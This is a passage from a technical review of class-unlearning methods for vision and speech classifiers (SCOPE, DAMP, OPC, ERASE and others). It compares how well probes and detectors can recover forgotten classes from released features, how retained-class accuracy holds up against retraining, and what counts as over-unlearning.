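where the gate g(z) is a number between 0 and 1. To compute it, SCOPE takes the highest forget-class score minus the highest retained-class score, multiplies by a constant τ, and applies the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If a forget class has the clearly higher score, g is near 1 and the projection applies in full. If a retained class does, g is near 0 and the features stay as they were.

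The first example above can be extended with two forget-class rows, (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), with every image exactly at its class's row. Projecting out (1, 0) everywhere would merge the two forget classes at (0, −0.8), but it would also merge the retained classes at (0, 0.8). For an image of the first retained class, the highest retained score is 1 and the highest forget score is −0.28, so an all-or-nothing gate leaves the image where it is. For an image of the first forget class, the two scores are reversed, and the gate moves the image to (0, −0.8). The gate thus merges the forget classes without moving the retained ones or losing accuracy on them.

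This gets around the problem in the same way as the earlier example of an extractor that recognises forgotten images perfectly. A real gate mistakes some retained images for forgotten ones, which harms the model's performance on them. *SCOPE* proves that this harm is at most a constant times √α, where α is the gate's average value on retained images. With 20 forget classes, α was at most 8.9% across the ten combinations.

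After the forget classes are merged, a probe can still detect their cluster and guess one of the K labels. SCOPE therefore also removes some directions in which the forgotten features vary widely, giving priority to those that contribute much to the forget scores and little to the retained scores. The next table shows how each part affects probe accuracy (%) on VCTK with Swin-T and ten forgotten speakers.

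| Version | Retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|
| Projection on every input, no gate | 80.9 | 0.0 |
| SCOPE | 92.4 | 0.0 |
| All-or-nothing gate | 92.3 | 0.0 |
| Gate, removing only the differences between forget means | 92.3 | 0.9 |
| Gate, removing random directions | 92.1 | 89.4 |

The gate raised retain accuracy by 11.5 points, with larger gains where the overlap was greater, up to 32.7 points. It made no difference to recovery. Nearly all of the forgetting came from the choice of directions.

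### Comparison with retraining

The table below compares SCOPE and POUR-P with retraining for 20 forget classes. Each score is the same harmonic mean as before, first for the deployed head and then for a probe.

| Dataset and network | Output: retrained | Output: SCOPE | Probe: retrained | Probe: POUR-P | Probe: SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 86.9 |
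| Tiny-ImageNet, Swin-T | 67.3 | 67.0 | 51.4 | 52.3 | 56.9 |
| VGGFace2-200, Swin-T | 98.8 | 98.9 | 33.5 | 60.2 | 97.4 |
| VCTK, Swin-T | 97.6 | 97.9 | 29.7 | 80.1 | 95.9 |

SCOPE beats retraining under the probe on all four, and its output scores are within 0.3 points of retraining's. This is strong evidence that forgetting a class in the features doesn't have to reduce accuracy at the output, at least when linear probes measure the forgetting in the features that the service releases.

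The advantage is largest for faces and voices. On VGGFace2-200, a score of 97.4 is possible only if the probe recognised at most about 5% of the forgotten people's photographs. If the probe on the retrained model classified at least 95% of the retained photographs correctly, its score of 33.5 means it recognised about 80% of the forgotten ones. By the same reasoning, the probe recognised about 56% of them after POUR-P.

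On CIFAR-100 the advantage is only 3.1 points, but the probe there was probably too weak to find what the retrained model kept. The retrained model's score of 83.8 implies a recovery of at most 28%, yet a separate probe, trained only to tell the 20 forgotten classes apart, was right 76.5% of the time on the training images. Similarly, SalUn's score of 79.2 in the same experiment implies at most 34%, yet Cai and colleagues' tuned probe recovered 70.59% after SalUn with the same dataset and number of classes. *SCOPE* also reports results for a linear probe trained to convergence, where its method had the lowest recovery in all 20 comparisons with 10 or 20 forget classes.

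The projection methods also differ widely on the probe that separates only the forgotten classes, for which chance is 5%. On CIFAR-100 the probe scored 99.9% after POUR-P, 8.1% after ESC and 3.8% after SCOPE. In an ideally collapsed network, projecting out the forgotten classes' head rows would put all 20 classes at the origin, where no probe could separate them. In the real network, the directions that POUR-P leaves behind separate them almost perfectly. SCOPE did not always bring the probe down to chance. On Tiny-ImageNet the probe scored 20.8% after SCOPE, compared with 68.1% for the retrained model.

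### Nonlinear probes and the trace of the gate

SCOPE's lead is less certain against more flexible classifiers. *SCOPE* reports 50 comparisons with 20 forget classes, using small neural networks of up to 1,024 units as probes. In 46 of them, the probes recovered the forgotten classes no better from SCOPE's features than from the retrained model's. The four exceptions were all for VGGFace2 with ResNet-18, where recovery was close to its maximum, so a neural network could still recognise most of the deleted people from those features, although a linear probe could not.

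The gate may itself reveal which images are of forgotten classes. With an all-or-nothing gate, the erased components of a projected vector are exactly zero, which almost never happens in a vector the gate left alone. Someone with labelled images could work out which directions were erased and flag every vector whose components along them are zero. A linear probe cannot easily do this, because it would have to separate values near zero from both larger and smaller ones, but a small neural network can. With 20 forgotten people, the flag shows only that a photograph is of one of the 20, but with a single forgotten person it would identify them.

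SCOPE's usual gate leaves small components instead of zeros, which makes the trace fainter. *SCOPE* reports that a detector without access to the model's internals found forgotten inputs no easier to spot than before. The face service described earlier releases its features, so its customers would have more information than that detector. The gate also needs the original head rows of the forget classes, so the service has to keep a working classifier for the people it has deleted.

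### Editing the weights at every depth

ESC, POUR-P and SCOPE act on the last features before the head. If a projection is applied at an earlier layer, later layers can rebuild what it removed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a probe recovered the class one layer after such an edit. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) therefore edit the weights at every depth in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*. Their method, DAMP, divides a network into five stages and changes the weights that receive each stage's output, without any training.

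At each stage, DAMP computes the mean of every class and subtracts from the forgotten class's mean the part that some combination of the retained means can reproduce. What is left gives the direction q to remove. The weights W of the next layer become

W(I − αqqᵀ),

where α sets the strength of the edit. Because q is perpendicular to every retained mean, the edited layer responds to those means exactly as before.

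The projection strength α depends on the stage's depth and on how easily a probe separates forgotten from retained images there. If the probe's accuracy is a, then α is (2a − 1) multiplied by the stage's number divided by the total number of stages. A probe accuracy of 90% at the second of five stages gives 0.8 × 2/5 = 0.32, and the same accuracy at the last stage gives 0.8. Early layers are changed less because they detect edges and textures used to recognize all classes.

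When DAMP removed several classes at once, it reduced output-level forget accuracy to 0.00% for every network and dataset below. The table gives output-level retain accuracy (%), with the retrained model's figure first.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 2 classes | CIFAR-100, 5 | Tiny-ImageNet, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer convolutional network | 92.94 / 90.34 | 68.13 / 67.42 | 54.69 / 34.68 |
| ResNet-18 | 87.96 / 83.92 | 59.55 / 60.84 | 53.15 / 52.12 |
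| Vision transformer | 79.10 / 80.16 | 46.80 / 47.96 | 37.07 / 37.40 |

DAMP mostly stays close to retraining, but the small network loses 20 points on Tiny-ImageNet. This may be because its last features have only 128 dimensions, while there are 190 retained classes. The means of the retained classes then normally span the whole space, leaving no direction specific to the forgotten classes.

Hatami and colleagues probe each layer with a measure they call selectivity:

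(fall in forget-versus-retain separability) − (fall in retain accuracy).

Separability is the probability that a probe ranks a random forgotten image above a random retained one, and both falls are measured from the original model. On CIFAR-10, with cats and dogs forgotten, DAMP came closer than the other unlearning methods to the retrained model's selectivity in the five-layer network.

This shows that DAMP somewhat resembles retraining, but not that it beats it. The measure combines forgetting and damage in one number, so a fall of 10 points in separability with no damage scores the same as a fall of 20 points with 10 points of damage. It also does not require the probe to identify the forgotten class. DAMP's retain accuracies therefore have no matching figures for probe recovery. Hatami and colleagues aim to match the retrained model rather than surpass it.

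For the vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, Hatami and colleagues added 3 to every α. The edit multiplies a layer's response along q by 1 − α, so an α between 3 and 4 reverses the response's sign and makes it two to three times as strong instead of removing it. This can stop the head from predicting the class, but a new probe could compensate by reversing the sign of its own weights.

*UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) also edits weights without training. It repeatedly weakens the late units that respond most strongly to the forgotten images. On ResNet-18, this cut output-level forget accuracy to 0% and kept retain accuracy within 1.15 points of retraining. However, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues report that neither UnAct nor any other method they tested removed the class from the last features before the head.

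## Moving the forgotten class to a single point or onto retained classes

A projection removes certain directions from the features but does not specify where the forgotten images end up. When POUR-P projects class 3 out of the three-class triangle, the images of class 3 land between the other two classes, and a new probe can still detect them. Other methods specify where the forgotten images go. One-point contraction sends them all to a single point, while R-ESC and ERASE send them to places that retained classes already occupy.

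### Shrinking the forgotten features to the origin

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *OPC*, introduced one-point contraction (OPC), which trains the whole network to give forgotten images scores close to zero. It minimises

(average of ℓ(f(x), y) over retained images) + λ · (average of ‖f(x)‖ over forgotten images),

where f(x) is the vector of class scores, ‖f(x)‖ is its length, ℓ is the usual loss and λ sets the strength of the contraction. Jung and colleagues chose zero because networks tend to produce short feature vectors for unfamiliar images. In their retrained models, images of the missing classes already had shorter features and less certain predictions than retained images did.

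Small scores guarantee uncertain predictions. To turn scores into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Jung and colleagues proved that if the scores for C classes form a vector of length at most r, the entropy of the probabilities is greater than

ln(1 + (C − 1) · e^(−r√(C/(C−1)))).

Entropy rises as the probabilities become more even and reaches its maximum, ln C, when all classes are equally likely. The bound approaches this maximum as r shrinks to zero. With ten classes and r = 1, the most confident prediction possible gives one class 24% and each of the others about 8%, which is an entropy of 2.22 out of a maximum of 2.30. With r = 10, a single class can get 99.98%.

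*One-Point Contraction*, the August 2026 revision of the paper, describes the contraction and maximum entropy as equivalent, but in general equal scores do not imply short features. ResNet-18 has 512 features and a ten-class head has only ten rows, so at least 502 directions have no effect on the scores, and class information could survive in them. On CIFAR-10, most of the class information seems to be gone. The similarity index described earlier, which is 1 for identical geometry, was 0.10 between OPC's features and the original model's on forgotten images, compared with 0.54 between a retrained model's and the original's. On retained images, OPC stayed closer to the original than retraining did (0.89 against 0.78).

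Jung and colleagues used two tests to see whether the forgotten classes could be recovered. The first, feature mapping, uses least squares to fit a matrix M that maps the unlearned model's features as closely as possible to the original model's. It then passes the mapped features of the forgotten images to the original model's head. The images used to fit M exclude the forgotten ones but may include other images of the same classes. In the revised paper, this linear map brought forget accuracy back to within 5–15% of the original model's across 14 unlearning methods. The test can show how little a method changed the features, but it is an unrealistic attack because it needs the original model, which can already recognise the class.

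The second test fits a new head with labels for all classes, so it is a linear probe. The table shows test accuracy (%) from the 2025 version for ResNet-18 with three forget classes. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits.

| Dataset and model | Output, retain | Feature mapping, forget | New head, forget | New head, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 94.40 | 94.80 | 95.07 | 94.11 |
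| CIFAR-10, retrained | 91.70 | 70.40 | 72.40 | 85.56 |
| CIFAR-10, OPC | 93.14 | 44.20 | 31.63 | 91.21 |
| SVHN, original | 91.11 | 94.96 | 95.51 | 90.60 |
| SVHN, retrained | 92.44 | 88.43 | 89.47 | 85.33 |
| SVHN, OPC | 94.14 | 50.64 | 45.52 | 91.38 |

On both datasets, recovery with a new head is more than 40 points lower after OPC than after retraining. OPC's output-level forget accuracy is at most 0.01%, and its retain accuracy is higher than the retrained model's. However, the retrained CIFAR-10 model is probably a weak reference. Jung and colleagues trained it with a learning rate ten times lower than the original model's, and Gao and colleagues' retrained model reached 95.37% with three classes removed, about two points higher than OPC.

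OPC also produced a less accurate model than retraining did on Tiny-ImageNet, where Jung and colleagues removed 20 classes from a vision transformer. Accuracy on the retained classes, measured at the model's output, was 81.13% after OPC and 82.82% after retraining. The new head correctly classified 31.82% of the forgotten training images after OPC and 70.72% after retraining, although both models started from ImageNet weights.

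Jung and colleagues also ran an attack that reconstructs a forgotten image from the gradient of the model's loss on it. Only the OPC model consistently resisted the attack. But it also worked on the retrained models, which were not trained on the forgotten images, so its success does not show that a model retains information about them. Most of the information in the reconstruction probably comes from the gradient, which is computed from the image itself.

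### A probe can learn what the point means

Jung and colleagues describe a recovery near 30% on CIFAR-10 as chance level, but guessing among ten classes would give 10%. On the forgotten training images, the new head scored 33.33%, the same score a classifier would get by assigning all images from three equally large classes to one of those classes.

The SVHN result fits the same explanation. The new head scored 47.15% on the forgotten training images, which show the digits 0, 1 and 2. The digit 1 makes up about 47% of SVHN's training images of those three digits, so the head apparently labelled almost every forgotten image as a 1. It had learned that features near the origin belong to the forgotten group, but it could not tell the three digits apart.

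When only one class is forgotten, a probe can't confuse it with other forgotten classes. Suppose three retained classes sit at the corners of the triangle and the forgotten class has collapsed to the centre. The probe from the earlier example of an unseen class, whose fourth row is zeros with a bias of 1/2, then gives the forgotten images 1/2 for their own class and 0 for the others. Images of the retained classes still score 1 for their own class, so the probe makes no mistakes. A perfect collapse therefore allows 100% recovery of the forgotten class, which is worse than retraining.

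*SCOPE* tests this on real features. In one variant of its method, the gate sends every input that appears to belong to a forget class to zero or another constant vector, instead of projecting it. A new probe could still recover K forget classes at a rate of 1/K, which is 5% for 20 classes, 50% for two and 100% for one.

A collapsed class can also leave a trace at the output. Jung and colleagues used OPC to make a model forget a random tenth of the SVHN training images, drawn from all ten digits. The OPC model correctly classified 7.5% of those images, compared with 92.9% for a retrained model. Anyone with a set of candidate images could therefore guess which ones had been deleted, because the model misclassifies almost exactly those.

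### How closely the moved images must match

The forgotten images are harder to find if their features overlap with those of retained images, as in the earlier example that spread a fourth class over the three corners of the triangle. *R-ESC* (Jeon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical method that does this by blending the mean of each forget class into the means of several retained classes at random. The forgotten images then have the right mean, but their spread around it can still differ from that of the retained images.

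Cai and colleagues proved how much a remaining difference can matter. They assume that all classes are equally large and that the deployed head assigns every forgotten image to the retained class chosen as its target. Let p be the share of a forget class's images that go to one target, Q the distribution of their features after the move, and P the distribution of the target class's own features. If p is below 1, the best possible classifier recognises at most

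KL(Q‖P) / (p − 1 − ln p)

of those images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) over features drawn from Q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

A short argument gives the bound. Let A be the part of the target's region where the best classifier answers with the forget class, and let a be the share of the moved images that fall in A. The classifier gives this answer only where forgotten images are at least as common as the target's own, which means pQ ≥ P throughout A. At most a share pa of the target's own images can therefore fall in A. Recording only whether an image falls in A cannot make Q and P look more different than they are, so

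KL(Q‖P) ≥ a·ln(a/(pa)) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − pa)).

The first term equals −a·ln p. Since ln x ≥ 1 − 1/x, the second is at least (1 − a) − (1 − pa) = −a(1 − p). Their sum is therefore at least a(p − 1 − ln p), and dividing by p − 1 − ln p gives the bound on a.

If one class out of 100 is forgotten and its images are split equally among the other 99, p is 1/99 and the bracketed term is about 3.61. A divergence of 0.1 then allows at most 2.8% recovery. At the same divergence, the limit is 7.6% with nine targets, as on CIFAR-10, and 52% with two. If all the forgotten images go to a single target, the bracketed term is zero and the formula gives no guarantee, because the forgotten class is as large as the target class.

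The low limits depend partly on these numbers of images. A firm that cares about only one deleted person could break the assumption of equal sizes by giving that person's photographs extra weight when it trains its classifier. The classifier would then recognise more of the photographs but also raise more false alarms. Only an exact match between Q and P rules this out. Cai and colleagues therefore separate two goals. Forget classes are unrecognisable if no probe can name them, and undetectable if no detector can tell forgotten images from retained ones better than by guessing.

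### How ERASE edits the features

ERASE is Cai and colleagues' method for meeting these conditions without changing the network. A variant, ERASE-M, stores more information about each class. Both apply the following steps to every image a customer submits.

1. Compute the image's features and project them onto the space spanned by the rows of the head. This leaves all the scores unchanged and removes the directions that the head ignores, where a probe could otherwise find the forgotten class.
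2. Check which class the head predicts. If it is a retained class, skip to step 4. If it is a forget class, pick a retained class at random as the target.
3. Take the offset of the features from the forget class's mean, reshape it so that the forgotten images spread out in the way the target's images do, and add the result to the target's mean.
4. Move the features along the head row of the target, or of the predicted class for images that skipped step 3, until the head is almost certain of that class.

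In step 3, the new features are

u = θ + Γ(z − μ),

where z is the projected feature vector, μ is the forget class's mean, θ is the target's mean and Γ is a matrix. Γ satisfies ΓΣΓ = R, where Σ is the covariance of the forget class and R is the covariance of the target. Among the maps that turn one normal distribution into the other, this one moves the features the least on average, which mathematicians call optimal transport.

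Suppose the forget class has its mean at (4, 0), with standard deviations of 2 and 1 along the two axes, and the target has its mean at (0, 3), with standard deviations of 1 and 3. If the axes vary independently, Γ halves the first coordinate of the offset from the mean and triples the second. A forgotten image at (6, 1) has an offset of (2, 1), which becomes (1, 3), so the image moves to (1, 6). It is one standard deviation above the mean on both axes before and after the move. Shifting only the mean would put the image at (2, 4). The forgotten images would then have the target's mean but be spread twice as widely as the target's along the first axis and a third as widely along the second, and a nonlinear classifier could use the difference.

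Several details keep the procedure from revealing which images were forgotten. The service stores each random choice, because an image whose features changed class with every query would obviously be a forgotten one. It also links edited copies of the same image, so that cropping a photograph doesn't produce a new target. Retained images go through steps 1 and 4 too. When Cai and colleagues applied step 4 only to the moved images, a small neural network could recover an entire forget class.

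The two variants differ in steps 2 and 3. In step 2, ERASE gives every retained class the same chance of being the target, while ERASE-M chooses classes in proportion to their number of training images. In step 3, ERASE-M uses a mean and covariance that the service stored for each class before any deletion request, or a mixture of several normal distributions if the class has enough images. ERASE stores only the average of the class means and one overall covariance, and has to predict the rest.

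ERASE predicts a target's mean by first subtracting the forget classes from the stored average, which gives the centre of the retained classes. It then steps from there in a direction set by the target's head row, since head rows tend to line up with class means, and fits the length of the step to the known forget-class means. For the covariance, it raises the average covariance of the K forget classes to the power K/(K+1) and rescales the result to the same total variance. For example, if a single forget class has variances of 9 and 1, the power is 1/2, which gives 3 and 1, and rescaling gives 7.5 and 2.5. The prediction is rounder than the forget class because one class is weak evidence about the shape of the others.

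### Recovery and accuracy compared with retraining

Cai and colleagues compared ERASE-M with retraining and with three other ways of choosing where the features go: LEACE, QLEACE and a pooled target. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023 as a method for removing a concept from features, makes the class means equal. Its successor, QLEACE, makes the class covariances equal as well. The pooled target moves all forgotten images to one broad normal distribution that covers all the retained classes.

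The table gives averages over 21 classification settings. The first two columns are feature-level forget accuracy (%) for a linear probe and for a small neural network. The last column is the chance (%) that a neural-network detector ranks a random forgotten image above a random retained one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Linear probe | Neural network | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.11 | 82.65 | 96.46 |
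| Retrained | 78.44 | 80.94 | 95.66 |
| LEACE | 22.83 | 71.01 | 94.74 |
| QLEACE | 0.11 | 9.27 | 83.15 |
| Pooled target | 0.13 | 9.10 | 83.40 |
| ERASE-M | 0.04 | 0.09 | 54.12 |

Recovery after ERASE-M is close to zero with both linear and neural-network probes. A linear probe alone wouldn't be enough to establish this, because recovery after LEACE triples when the probe is a neural network. QLEACE and the pooled target resist recovery much better than LEACE, but both still put forgotten images where there are no retained images. A broad distribution over all the retained classes includes the gaps between their clusters, and any image in a gap is probably a forgotten one.

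ERASE-M achieves this without losing accuracy on the retained classes. Feature-level retain accuracy averaged 81.28% over the 21 settings. On ModelNet40 with one forget class, the original model's head classified 93.07% of the retained shapes correctly, and a new probe on ERASE's features scored the same. On CIFAR-100 with five forget classes, output-level retain accuracy was 78.42% with ERASE and about 78.5% with retraining, the latter inferred from the harmonic mean that Cai and colleagues report.

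The gate preserves accuracy because it moves a retained image only if the original model had already mistaken it for a forget class, so the edit cannot make a correct prediction wrong. Step 4 then pushes every image towards the class that the head predicts for it, so the released features already contain the head's decision, and a new probe can easily reproduce it. This probably raises the probe's retain accuracy a little, and makes that accuracy a weaker measure of the quality of the underlying features than it would be for an unedited model.

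R-ESC and the projection methods did worse in most of these tests. With 20 forget classes on CIFAR-100, R-ESC reduced linear recovery to 1.11%, but its feature-level retain accuracy was 69.58%, compared with 78.07% for ERASE. After POUR-P, the linear probe still recovered 77.89%. The score in *SCOPE* for the same setting implies at most 25%, which is further evidence that the probe in *SCOPE* was too weak. With a frozen face-recognition backbone, however, R-ESC, ESC, POUR-P and ERASE all reduced linear recovery to about zero, while retraining left it at 98.89% for one forgotten person.

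The gap between ERASE and the other methods is widest for networks that label parts of an image. The table shows how well new classifiers recovered five forgotten kinds of object in PASCAL VOC photographs, measured in percent by overlap for outlines and average precision for boxes.

| Model | Outlines | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.56 | 63.38 |
| Retrained | 42.26 | 40.11 |
| POUR-P | 66.27 | 62.64 |
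| ESC | 11.38 | 50.84 |
| R-ESC | 9.81 | 55.10 |
| ERASE | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| ERASE-M | 0.00 | 0.49 |

In these tasks, ERASE treats each pixel or region as a separate input and turns most of those from the forgotten class into background. For bounding boxes, retraining removed more than any of the three older editing methods did.

ERASE relies heavily on random targets. When Cai and colleagues replaced them with targets ranked by the head's scores, average linear recovery rose from about 0.1% to 17.05%. Ranking tends to send similar images to the same few classes. If it sent most forgotten wolf images to the fox class, for instance, they would make up a large share of the images there, and the recovery bound would be weak.

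To make the comparison fairer, Cai and colleagues tuned every baseline over the settings suggested in its own paper, on the same half of the test images that they used to tune the probes. When they swapped the halves, ERASE or ERASE-M still had the best harmonic mean under a new probe in every setting they list for CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet, ModelNet40 and the outline and box tasks.

### Whether a detector can find the moved images

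Forgotten images can remain detectable even when their classes are hard to recover. With 20 forget classes on CIFAR-100, a detector told forgotten images from retained ones about as well with ERASE's features (90.4%) as with a retrained model's (89.8%). ERASE hid only which of the 20 classes an image came from. A probe trained to name the class stayed near the 5% expected from guessing, while the same probe reached 45.7% on R-ESC's features. If a face service has deleted only one person, detecting a forgotten image also identifies that person, so ERASE would offer much less protection than its probe results suggest.

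ERASE-M reduced the detector's score to 50.4% in the same test. Its stored covariances account for much of the difference. Over the 21 settings, a neural-network detector scored 54.1% against the full method, but 73.8% when Cai and colleagues used the stored means and left the covariance of the forgotten images' features unchanged. A linear detector scored about 54% in both cases, so it did not detect the mismatch in covariance. The neural-network detector scored 89.1% against R-ESC, which matches only the means.

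They also tried nearest neighbours, decision trees, statistics beyond the mean and covariance, and detectors designed against the method. Detection stayed closest to chance for ERASE-M in every test. ERASE cannot offer the same guarantee, because many class distributions fit the little it stores, and a detector could separate some of them almost perfectly.

### Accuracy on new tasks

Features that a service releases are usually meant to work for classes outside its own list. Cai and colleagues tested this on faces of new people, new ImageNet classes and new kinds of three-dimensional shape. ERASE and ERASE-M kept most of the original features' accuracy on these tasks.

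A comparison version of ERASE replaces every image with one fixed vector for its target class. Its deployed predictions are the same as ERASE's, but all images with the same target become identical, so a new classifier can do no better than predict the most common new label for each target. ERASE did far better because Γ is invertible, so the moved images keep their differences from one another. Drawing a random feature vector from the target class would hide a forgotten image just as well, but ERASE avoids this because it would destroy all other information about the image.

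The edit could still harm new tasks in two ways. First, Step 1 keeps at most as many directions as the head has rows, so a 100-class ResNet-18 goes from 512 dimensions to at most 100, and a ten-class one to at most ten. Second, the gate will sometimes misidentify a stranger as a deleted person. Because the target is random for each image, two photographs of that stranger could then end up among different people and be hard to match. Both problems should be small with many classes and few deletions, and larger with few classes and many deletions.

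### The weights still contain the class

The main objection to ERASE is that it removes nothing from the model. The extractor and head are unchanged, so anyone who obtained them could skip the edit and train a probe on the original features, with an average recovery of 80.11%. The service also keeps the deleted class's head row, mean and covariance, because the gate and the transport need them. Someone who stole these could recognise the deleted person without collecting any photographs, and could use the stored maps to reverse the edits.

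Cai and colleagues reply that the method is for a hosted service that keeps its weights private, so customers see only the edited features. They are right about that service, where retraining would protect the deleted person far less than the method does. But the method does not protect that person if the company publishes its model or the weights leak, and it does not stop the company's own staff from using the original features. ESC, POUR-P and SCOPE have the same limitation.

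Methods that change the weights, such as OPC and COLA, avoid the problem, at least in principle. Jeon and colleagues propose COLA (collapse-and-align) in their paper on measuring strong unlearning. It first collapses the forgotten images' representations inside the network, then realigns the retained ones. By their own measure, COLA consistently left less information about the forgotten data in the intermediate layers, on datasets up to the size of ImageNet. But if the collapsed representations end up close together, a probe trained with labels could find them as easily as it finds OPC's.

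Training an extractor to reproduce ERASE-M's edits would combine the two approaches, but it would probably be difficult because the targets are random. The network would have no rule for where to map a new photograph of the forgotten class.

ERASE-M therefore erases the forgotten classes from the released features more fully than retraining does, without the loss of output accuracy that Gao and colleagues suggested would result. The deployed model is as accurate on the retained classes as the original, and the extractor is exactly as transferable as before. The released features are less transferable, mostly to the forgotten classes and to a smaller extent to other new tasks.

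## Whether forgetting more than retraining is a gain or a fault

A probe recovers almost none of the forgotten classes from a model unlearned with ERASE-M, but most of them from a retrained model. Cai and colleagues count this as a success. Under Bhattacharjee and colleagues' standard, an unlearned model should look as if it had never trained on the deleted data, so the same result is a fault.

### Comparing a model with a range of retrained ones

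To apply this standard, Bhattacharjee and colleagues train several models from scratch without the deleted data, each from a different random start. They run the same probe on the same layer of every model, and the retrained models' scores give a range. The ProbeGap of an unlearned model at that layer is

|its probe score − the average score of the retrained models|.

A good method scores within the range at every layer. They report every layer because the class could remain hidden in an unchecked one. A score far above the range means the method has hidden the class without removing it. They use the term "over-unlearning" for a score far below the range.

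They tried this on the digit 3 in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on the dresses in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. The network had two convolutional layers, a layer of 64 units and a head. They applied 14 unlearning methods to three original models per dataset, tuned the methods to come close to retraining, and compared the results with five retrained models.

Three probes take the 64 features as input. The first fits a new head to all ten classes by ridge regression, a form of least squares, and measures its accuracy on the forgotten class. The second is the feature-mapping test described earlier, which reuses the original model's head. The third fits a linear function to targets of 1 for forgotten images and 0 for all others, and measures R², the share of the variation in the targets that the function explains. The table gives the MNIST results for some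 of the methods.

| Model | New head, forget (%) | Feature mapping, forget (%) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5 | 97.1 | 0.84 |
| Retrained (range of five) | 94–96 | 47–71 | 0.66–0.75 |
| Output unit deleted | 97.5 | 97.1 | 0.84 |
| Random labels | 98.5 | 96.5 | 0.82 |
| NegGrad+ | 96.8 | 93.3 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning with a sparsity penalty | 94.9 | 86.3 | 0.77 |
| Projection | 78.6 | 18.9 | 0.38 |
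| Projection, tuned to match the new head | 96.6 | 11.1 | 0.57 |
| LEACE | 79.4 | 4.5 | 0.40 |

On both datasets, every method that trains the network scored above the retrained range on feature mapping and R². Every method that edits directions out of the features scored below the range on R². The two groups differed less clearly on the new head, where several methods from each group fell within the retrained range on Fashion-MNIST. No method fell within the range on all three probes.

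The second projection in the table shows how much the choice of probe matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose how many directions to remove so that a new head would recover about as much as it does from a retrained model. The new head did so, but the other two probes scored far below the range. A score below the range also doesn't mean that the class is gone, since a new head still recognised 79% of the 3s after LEACE.

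ProbeGap ignores the sign of the difference, so it treats forgetting too much and forgetting too little alike. On feature mapping, the gap is about 54 points for LEACE and about 39 for deleting the output unit, so the deletion scores better even though it changed no features. That ranking makes sense if the goal is to match a retrained model's features, but anyone who wants the class to be unrecognisable would reverse it.

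In the CIFAR-10 experiment, with cats as the forgotten class, unlearning's lead over retraining seems much larger. A new head correctly classified 85.1% of cats from a ResNet-18's original features, 65.8% from a retrained model's features and 0.0% after a projection. Accuracy on the retained classes, measured at the model's output, was 94.5% after the projection and 94.4% after retraining.

However, the 0.0% is partly due to the probe. Removing a single direction also gave 0.0%, and that edit only makes the average features of cats equal to the average features of everything else. A least-squares head with a bias term then gives "cat" the same score on every image, equal to the share of cats in the training data, about 0.099. The ten scores sum to 1, so the other nine average about 0.100, and at least one of them is always higher than the score for "cat". A probe trained with the usual loss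 could raise the bias for cats, as in the earlier example of a class collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

### The class comes back one layer later

In the MNIST network, the projection acts on the input to the 64-unit layer. R² fell to 0.014 at that input but was 0.46 one layer later, still below the retrained range.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, after the exact form of the edit, R² at the edited layer is at most t/(1 + t). The quantity t is the share of forgotten images times the squared distance remaining between the forgotten and retained means, with distance measured in units of the retained features' spread. If 10% of the images are forgotten and the means are still 3 units apart, t is 0.9 and R² can be at most 0.47. If the means coincide, R² is zero.

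The limit does not hold at the next layer, because that layer is nonlinear. Suppose a feature x is 0 on every retained image, +1 on half of the forgotten images and −1 on the other half. Its mean is 0 on both the retained and the forgotten images, so R² is 0. If the next layer has one unit that computes max(0, x) and another that computes max(0, −x), their outputs sum to 1 on every forgotten image and to 0 on every retained one. A linear probe on that layer separates forgotten from retained images perfectly. A service that edits one layer and releases the features of a later one may therefore make the class recoverable again.

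### Information scores with retraining at zero

Jeon and colleagues also measure unlearning from the retrained model, but they keep the sign. They train a small network to estimate how much information each layer carries about whether an image belongs to the forget set, and add up the estimates over the later layers. If the totals for the unlearned, retrained and original models are U, R and O, the score is

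(U − R) / (O − R).

The retrained model scores 0 and the original scores 1. Jeon and colleagues call a negative score over-unlearning, because the model then carries less information about the forget set than a retrained one. They rank methods by closeness to 0, so a negative score counts against a method just as a positive one does.

With one CIFAR-10 class forgotten, SalUn scored 0.936 and gradient ascent 0.334. SCRUB scored −0.056, with a test accuracy of 95.37% against 95.64% for retraining. EU-10, which retrains only the last ten layers, scored −0.349, with a test accuracy of 93.61%. EU-10 fits the trade-off that Gao and colleagues proposed, since it is two points less accurate than retraining and carries less information about the class. On ImageNet, with five classes forgotten, EU-10 was ten points less accurate than retraining and scored only −0.051.

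A network with random weights scored −1.281 on CIFAR-10 and −2.955 on CIFAR-100, which shows how far below retraining a model can score. On CIFAR-10, the information gap between the original model and the random network is 2.281 times the gap between the original and retrained models, so retraining removes about 44% of what the original had gained over an untrained network. On CIFAR-100, it removes about 25%.

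A model can score near zero and still have features unlike a retrained model's. Yong and colleagues apply a stricter standard, that both the features and their change from the original model should match what retraining produces. They measured the cosine of the angle between the average feature shift in the unlearned model and that in a retrained model. On forgotten images, SCRUB scored 0.925, close to the 0.956 of a separately retrained model. On retained images it scored −0.280, an angle of about 106°, against 0.543 for the retrained model, so SCRUB had moved those features in a largely unrelated direction.

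Yong and colleagues present their standard as a diagnostic and "not as a universal axiom". They treat a model outside the range of retrained models as inconsistent with retraining, but accept that a model inside the range may still have forgotten incompletely.

### Damage near the forgotten class

A practical reason to stay close to retraining is that erasing more might harm classes similar to the erased one. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2025) calls this harm over-unlearning and measures it by comparing the unlearned model with the original, not with a retrained one.

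1. Change the pixels of each forgotten image slightly, in a way that raises the original model's loss. This moves the image towards the boundary with another class.
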